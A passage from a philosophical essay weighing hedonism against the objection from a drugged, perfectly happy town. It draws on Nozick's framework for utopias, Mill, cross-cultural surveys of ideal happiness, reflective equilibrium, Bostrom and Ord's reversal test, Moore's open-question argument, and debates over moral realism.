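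A planner that gives freedom a finite weight avoids the paradox, because it can score the three options and choose the highest. But it may then have to make Prude read the book. Nozick proposed keeping rights out of the ranking, so that each man first decides whether to read the book himself and society ranks only the options that remain. Lewd then reads the book and Prude does not, although both would have preferred the reverse. Most of us would readily accept this outcome to avoid having an official decide what we read.

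### Communities that people can leave

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick describes a society in which no planner has to choose one way of life for everyone. He lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Picasso and asks whether any single kind of life could be best for all of them. He proposes a framework for utopias in which people form whatever communities they like. A community can share all its property, ban novels or put the drug in its own water, as long as it does not force anyone to join or stay.

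Nozick compares his framework to a filter. People try many kinds of community, and those that nobody wants to live in disappear, whereas a designer tries to work out the best community in advance. The filter suits people who do not know what is good for them. It also answers Kant's worry about disagreement, since a monk and an adventurer can live in different places.

Someone still has to stop communities from attacking one another and from locking their members in. But members who are free to leave may have little to take with them. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Hutterite colony had expelled some men after they joined another church. They had worked there for years and asked for a share of its property, but the Supreme Court of Canada held that it all belonged to the colony, as they had agreed. If the planner makes colonies pay people who leave, it may destroy communities that depend on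 sharing everything. If it doesn't, some people will stay because they can't afford to go.

Children are a harder case, because they have not chosen their community. Nozick accepts that someone must make sure they learn about the alternatives, and that some parents will want to keep this knowledge from them. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, although the state required attendance until age 16. Justice William O. Douglas partly dissented because he thought the courts should ask the children what they wanted. An enforcer that decides such cases needs some idea of what a child must know to have a good life, or at least to choose one.

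The filter also does not necessarily select the best communities. If the drug removes any wish to leave, people will move into the drug community and never move out. Suppose that 1 per cent of the people outside join each year, and that births and deaths do not change the proportions. The share of people living outside would fall to 37 per cent of its starting level after 100 years and to about 5 per cent after 300. Nobody would have been forced to join, but the community would have grown because its members had lost the wish to leave, whether or not it was the best place to live.

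The enforcer could make everyone sober up once a year and ask whether they wanted to stay, but it would have to decide whether to trust the sober answer or the drugged one. Mill would probably object to a permanent drug. He thought the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because that person uses his freedom to give up all his later freedom. The same reasoning would rule out a drug that nobody can ever stop wanting, but not one that wears off within a few days.

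### What a limited planner still has to decide

Most of the horror of the World State and the humanoids comes from what they do to people against their will, and a planner limited by Mill's rule or Nozick's framework would do very little of that. It would also need much less of a definition of the good than an unlimited planner, because it would leave each resident to find out which life is best for them.

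A planner limited to protecting freedom still needs a partial definition of the good. To apply Mill's rule, it has to know what counts as harm, and it cannot protect children or set a price for leaving a colony without some view of what people need. Constraints also leave many options open. If the planner can afford either a hospital or a university and is free to build either, respect for freedom gives it no basis for choosing. It could let the residents vote, but then they would need to decide what was worth having. And a powerful planner that can foresee the results of every set of rules cannot avoid influencing how people live, whether it chooses one set over another or does nothing.

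If people would still dislike the drugged town had nobody drugged it, no limit on the planner can answer their objection. The framework would allow the town if its adult residents had chosen it, and the natural spring could produce it without a planner. Mill's rule still lets the planner try to persuade people, so the planner has to decide what to tell someone who asks whether moving there would be good for her.

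## How far can our rejection of these worlds be trusted?

The unacceptable-world objection relies on a judgement about what life in the drugged town is worth. Its third step says that the town is not the best possible world. Most people accept this because the town seems to lack something when they imagine it, not because they have derived it from anything else. They could be mistaken, as people often have been about unfamiliar ways of living. A useful first step is to find out how widely people share the judgement.

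### What people say they want

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked 2,392 people in nine places, including China, India, Peru and the United States, how much of various good things they would choose to have. On the scale for happiness, 0 meant only sadness and 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". Similar scales covered health, freedom, pleasure and self-esteem. A second survey used the same questions with 5,650 people in 27 countries.

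Average answers in both surveys mostly fell between 70 and 80. In the first, fewer than one person in ten chose the maximum for happiness, while more than a third chose it for health. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing. It rose only to 120 when people imagined a pill that would keep them young, though 29 per cent then wanted to live for ever. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*, Hornsey says people wanted "about 75% of a good thing".

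The scale measures a mixture of happiness and sadness, so these answers may be weaker evidence against a planner who maximises happiness than they seem. Someone who chooses 75 may want to be sad at her father's funeral without wanting her good days to be any less good. The answers about health also call for caution. Up to two-thirds of people asked for less than complete health, and it is hard to believe that they wanted to be a little ill. Some were probably thinking about what they could expect, or avoiding the end of the scale.

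People in countries with a strong Buddhist, Confucian, Hindu, Jain or Taoist tradition gave lower answers, averaging about 72 in the second survey compared with 78 elsewhere. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) divide countries differently. In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, they argue that the ideal of maximum happiness belongs mainly to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They reanalysed two surveys with almost 20,000 participants in more than 60 countries, which asked how an "ideal or perfect person" would answer questions about satisfaction with life. In Germany, 86 per cent thought the ideal person would be at least very happy, while in Bhutan, whose government measures Gross National Happiness, more than 80 per cent set the ideal lower.

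Even in north-western Europe, however, the average ideal was 7.45 on a scale from 1 to 9, and in the larger survey only about 15 per cent of people overall chose the top. "Maximisation" is therefore a strong word for what Krys and colleagues found. The ranking of countries also seems to depend on the question. In the second survey by Hornsey and colleagues, Germany had one of the lowest averages of the 27 countries, at 72, while Mexico had the highest, at 84, and Indonesia averaged 82. Those averages cover five good things, not just happiness, but they give little support to the idea that Westerners want the most.

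Unlike the previous two surveys, *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) asked people to give something up. It presented 2,699 Americans with choices such as a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep, or one paying $140,000 that allowed six. Depending on the version of the survey, people said which option they would choose, which would make them happier or more satisfied, or both. The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time. When they differed, people often chose the option that offered more purpose, more control over life, a happier family or higher social status. People were also more likely to choose the better-paid option than to expect it to make them happier.

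The first three of those resemble items on an objective list, so a critic of hedonism will welcome them. But few philosophers put social status on their lists, and taking the money despite one's own forecast looks more like a mistake than an insight. The survey records only what people would choose, so it cannot show which choices reflect real goods and which are mistakes. A later study, *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014), asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between bundles of good things, and estimated how much each mattered to them. Family, health, security, values and freedom ranked high alongside happiness and satisfaction with life. Happiness was listed separately, so these people did not seem to want the other things only for the happiness they bring. However, it is hard to imagine one's family doing better while one's own happiness stays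 the same.

Together the surveys make it unlikely that only philosophers and readers of novels want more from life than happiness. Silverstein's distinction still applies, since what people care about may not be what makes their lives better. People may also form their ideals partly by taking the life they know and adding a little. An ideal lifespan of 90 is only modestly longer than people already expect to live, and Krys and colleagues found that countries with more satisfied citizens also had higher ideals of satisfaction.

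### Letting a case overturn a theory

The philosopher John Rawls gave the usual account of how a judgement about a case can count against a theory. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he recommends starting with our considered judgements, the ones we make confidently, when we are calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. We then look for principles that explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, we may revise either, and we keep adjusting until they fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

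When a theory of the good conflicts with one of our judgements, we may have to give up either one. If the theory explains hundreds of our other judgements simply and we hold the conflicting one weakly, we should probably give up the judgement. But we are surer that slavery is wrong than we are of any theory that might be used to defend it, so we should reject any such theory. On this method, the drugged town can refute hedonism if we are more confident that the town falls short than that happiness is the only good.

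Richard Brandt complained that the method might only rearrange our prejudices. A slaveholder in 1800 could have brought his principles and judgements into agreement, and they would still have been terrible. One answer is to require that principles and judgements also fit what we know about psychology, history and how people came to hold their judgements. The slaveholder would then have had to explain why his opinions served his interests so well. By the same standard, anyone who rejects the drugged town should examine what might have produced that rejection.

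### Unfamiliar lives and sinister towns

Nobody has lived for years at a happiness of 9.5. When people try to picture it, they tend to think of an addict with a vacant stare, because that is the nearest thing they have seen. Similarly, a person who had been deaf from birth and knew nothing of music might see no point in a concert, because he couldn't hear what makes it good. The main attraction of the drugged town is its residents' mood, which is also what outsiders are worst at imagining.

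Fiction has also taught people to expect something nasty behind contentment. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), the gentle, idle Eloi turn out to be food for the Morlocks, who live underground. Ursula Le Guin used this expectation in "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973). Her narrator describes a joyful city, doubts that the reader believes in it, and then reveals that its happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar. The narrator asks whether the city is more credible now, and for many readers it is. This is odd, since happiness doesn't require a child's misery. The child is there to provide the conflict that the story, like *Brave New World*, needs.

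Our circumstances may have shaped our standards, much as the widows near Calcutta had learned to expect little from their health. Everyone has had to put up with effort, loss and death. People who cannot avoid a hardship have good reason to find some dignity in it, and they may go on admiring it after it has become unnecessary.

The more likely these explanations make it that we would dislike the town even if hedonism were true, the weaker our dislike is as evidence against hedonism. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a woman is 60 per cent confident in hedonism before she hears about the town, and thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that she will dislike it if hedonism is false. If she would have only a 20 per cent chance of disliking it were hedonism true, her dislike should reduce her confidence in hedonism to 24 per cent. But if unfamiliarity and too many novels would raise that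 chance to 70 per cent, her confidence should fall only to about 53 per cent.

Critics of hedonism can reduce the problem by comparing the drugged town with another imaginary town rather than with ordinary life. People in the second town are just as happy, but they also have close friends and understand the world. Both towns are unfamiliar and suspiciously contented, so neither feature can explain a preference for the second. Most people do seem to prefer it, but as with the experience machine, they give up no happiness by doing so, so their preference may reflect only a slight doubt about hedonism.

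### The reversal test

In "The Reversal Test" (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. The test is to ask people who think raising some quantity would make things worse whether lowering it would make things better. If they say no, they are claiming that the present level is at or near the best one. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so they need to explain it. If they can't, they probably just prefer things as they are. Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence, but the test also works for mood.

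Suppose the planner offers to raise the ordinary town's average happiness permanently from 6.5 to 6.7, and some residents object. Hardly any of them will want it to fall to 6.3 instead, so they must explain why 6.5 is about right. Evolution did not tune our moods to make us happy, so its role in shaping them is a weak reason not to interfere. The residents could instead point out that the treatment may have side effects or cost too much. Bostrom and Ord accept reasons of that kind, which concern the risks and costs of a change rather than the level itself.

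A second version of the test gives people a reason to stop thinking of the present level as special. A mineral seeps into the town's water and will lower everyone's mood from 6.5 to 6.3. Nobody can remove it, so the residents take a harmless treatment that permanently raises mood by 0.2 points, which keeps them at 6.5. Years later the mineral washes away, and their mood is about to rise to 6.7. If it seems absurd for them to put another depressing mineral in the water to prevent this, then 6.7 is presumably better than 6.5, and it is hard to see what was wrong with the original offer.

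Fifteen such steps would take the town to 9.5, the level of the drugged town. A resident may have a real reason to stop at some step, so this does not show that the drugged town is best. People might no longer grieve for their friends, or might feel too good to notice that a child was ill. Critics therefore need to show that some step would damage something besides mood, such as love or attention to other people. If nothing else suffers at any step, they have no good reason to refuse a town at 9.5 that keeps everything else the ordinary town has. Much of the dislike of artificial happiness may then be a dislike of what people assume they would have to give up for it.

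The same test is less informative about a choice between two utopias. Someone who prefers a happy town where people have friends to an equally happy town where they don't isn't defending the present, because she lives in neither town.

### The residents approve

The residents of the drugged town think it is an excellent place. Outsiders who disagree are telling them that their lives lack something, although the residents know those lives far better.

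In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill says that the better of two pleasures is the one that people who have experienced both would choose. If a fool disagrees with Socrates about how to live, it is only because the fool knows just one side of the question. By that rule, most residents of the drugged town are poor judges because they were born there and know nothing else, and we are poor judges too. The best judges would be people who had moved from one town to the other, but the move changes them.

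The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a similar difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines being invited to become a vampire. Her friends who have become vampires all say that it is wonderful and that she can't understand it until she tries it. She can't tell whether they have discovered that being a vampire is good or have merely become creatures who like it.

People's approval of a place is good evidence about it only if they would not have approved of a worse one. If the drug is strong enough, residents would be just as enthusiastic about the town after the planner had burned down the library and locked them in a prison. We could then learn how they felt from their praise, but almost nothing about the town. Similarly, a patient of the humanoids who wakes from surgery delighted with his new life has changed his mind without learning anything, and we don't usually count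 that as correcting a mistake.

A milder drug might leave people's judgement intact. Its users could still tell a good baker from a bad one, notice when a friend was unhappy and complain about the roads. If some of them spent a year in an undrugged town, until the drug had worn off completely, and then went back because they had compared the two lives and not because they craved the drug, their verdict would deserve a great deal of weight, probably more than that of a reader who had thought about them for ten minutes. But this town, whose people can still judge things and care about one another, has kept much of what the original drugged town seemed to lack.

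The same test applies to outsiders. If they would condemn any society different enough from their own, their condemnation is no better informed than the prisoners' praise.

### Moore's questions

All this assumes that there is something to be right or wrong about, as the philosopher G. E. Moore believed. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he considered the idea that "good" means "pleasant". If it did, he argued, asking whether pleasure is good would be as pointless as asking whether pleasure is pleasant. But the first question seems to be a real one, on which people who understand the words can disagree. Moore thought any other definition would fail in the same way, and he concluded that nobody can define "good" in other terms.

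This open-question argument is about the meaning of the word "good". A hedonist who accepts it may still hold that pleasure is the only good, just as water is H₂O although nobody could have learned that from the meaning of the word "water". If the argument works, nobody can win the dispute by definition, because a person who says that the drugged town is not the best possible world may be wrong but isn't contradicting himself.

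In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore recommended testing whether something is good in itself by imagining it existing entirely alone. He asked readers to picture two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as they could imagine and the other a heap of filth. He thought it was still better for the beautiful one to exist, though he added later in the book that beauty nobody notices has very little value. In *Ethics* (1912), he used the same method to raise the unacceptable-world objection to hedonism, without involving drugs or a planner. Hedonists, he argued, must say that a world containing only pleasure, with no knowledge, love or enjoyment of beauty, is better than a world that has all of these, as long as the first contains even slightly more pleasure in total.

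Hedonists can use the method too. A world of accurate beliefs held by minds that feel nothing seems worthless, while a world containing a single happy afternoon seems to be worth something, so perhaps pleasure is the only thing that is good by itself. Moore could answer with another of his principles, that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Knowledge alone might be worth nothing and the pleasure of an afternoon 5, while the pleasure of understanding something is worth 20. That reply is reasonable, but it limits what his own method can tell us, because if things change in value when they are combined, judging them one at a time won't show what a good world should contain.

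### Is pleasure's goodness something we feel?

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, who, as Sharon Hewitt, questioned what the experience machine shows, thinks Moore overlooked a way of knowing what is good. In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, a summary of her 2016 book, she argues that we observe goodness directly whenever we feel pleasure. She argues that a scientist listing every quality of human experience could describe colours and smells, but would eventually reach two qualities that the scientist could only call good and bad. In her view, if nobody had ever felt either, nobody would know what it meant for something to be good in itself.

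She answers the open question by distinguishing several senses of "good". It makes sense to ask whether a pleasure is good, because it may have bad effects or come from a cruel character. But in her view, we cannot sensibly say that pleasant feelings are bad in themselves in every way. She accepts that a torturer's pleasure is good purely as a feeling, but holds that the harm his cruelty does far outweighs it.

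The philosopher Sharon Street argues instead that pain is bad because of our attitude to it, which is to take the sensation as a reason to make it stop. Rawlette replies that pain has two parts. Patients on morphine sometimes still feel the sensation but no longer feel that it is bad, so the badness seems to be a further feeling. She also describes how Paul Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for people who could not feel pain in their hands and feet because of leprosy. The wearers carried on despite signals that they were injuring themselves. When Brand's team delivered a painful warning to a part of the body that could still feel, patients switched the system off.

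Brand's failure shows that a warning has to move people to act, and that information often doesn't. Street could agree, since on her view pain is precisely a sensation that moves us. The morphine cases are harder for her, but even if Rawlette is right about them, people learn from their pleasures only that pleasure is good, not that nothing else is. Rawlette closes the gap by making the felt quality part of what "good in itself" means. But we may get an idea from one kind of thing and then find that it applies to others. Children learn what length is from sticks and tables, and invisible radio waves also have length.

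If Rawlette is right, the unacceptable-world objection loses nearly all its force. People often judge a state of affairs by imagining it and noticing how they feel, but she points out that these feelings are not part of the state of affairs. The value of the drugged town would depend on how its residents feel, not on how we feel when we imagine it.

### If there are no moral facts

Street and many other philosophers deny that anything is good independently of what people value. J. L. Mackie went further in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), arguing that ordinary moral claims are about objective values and that no such values exist. If no such values exist, then no world is objectively the best possible one, including the drugged town. The objection would refute hedonism along with all its rivals, and give nobody a reason to prefer one to another.

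On a view like Street's, the objection still applies to someone who claims to value only happiness but rejects the town. Her reaction reveals that she also values other things, so she should change either her theory or her reaction. Reflective equilibrium then becomes a way for people to work out what they value, rather than a method for discovering facts about the good. The objection has no force against a hedonist who has thought carefully about the town, understands it and would be glad to see it built, because he isn't overlooking anything he cares about.

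If there are no independent facts about what is good, doubts about our reactions also carry different weight. Unfamiliarity still matters, because a person can be wrong about whether she would value a life she has failed to imagine. An evolutionary explanation of our reactions matters much less. If there were independent facts, and we loved friendship and discovery only because they once helped our ancestors survive, it would be a lucky accident if our feelings matched those facts. Street used this argument against moral realism in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). Without such facts, our feelings can't fail to match them, so learning why we love our friends gives us no reason to love them less.

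The residents' approval becomes harder to dismiss, because nobody can say that they have the facts wrong, only that they value different things than we do. But this does not oblige us to want their town. Before the planner acts, the residents either do not exist or want something else, and their later approval will be an effect of its actions. People deciding whether to let the planner go ahead can only use the values they have now, including any respect they have for the values of those who come after them.
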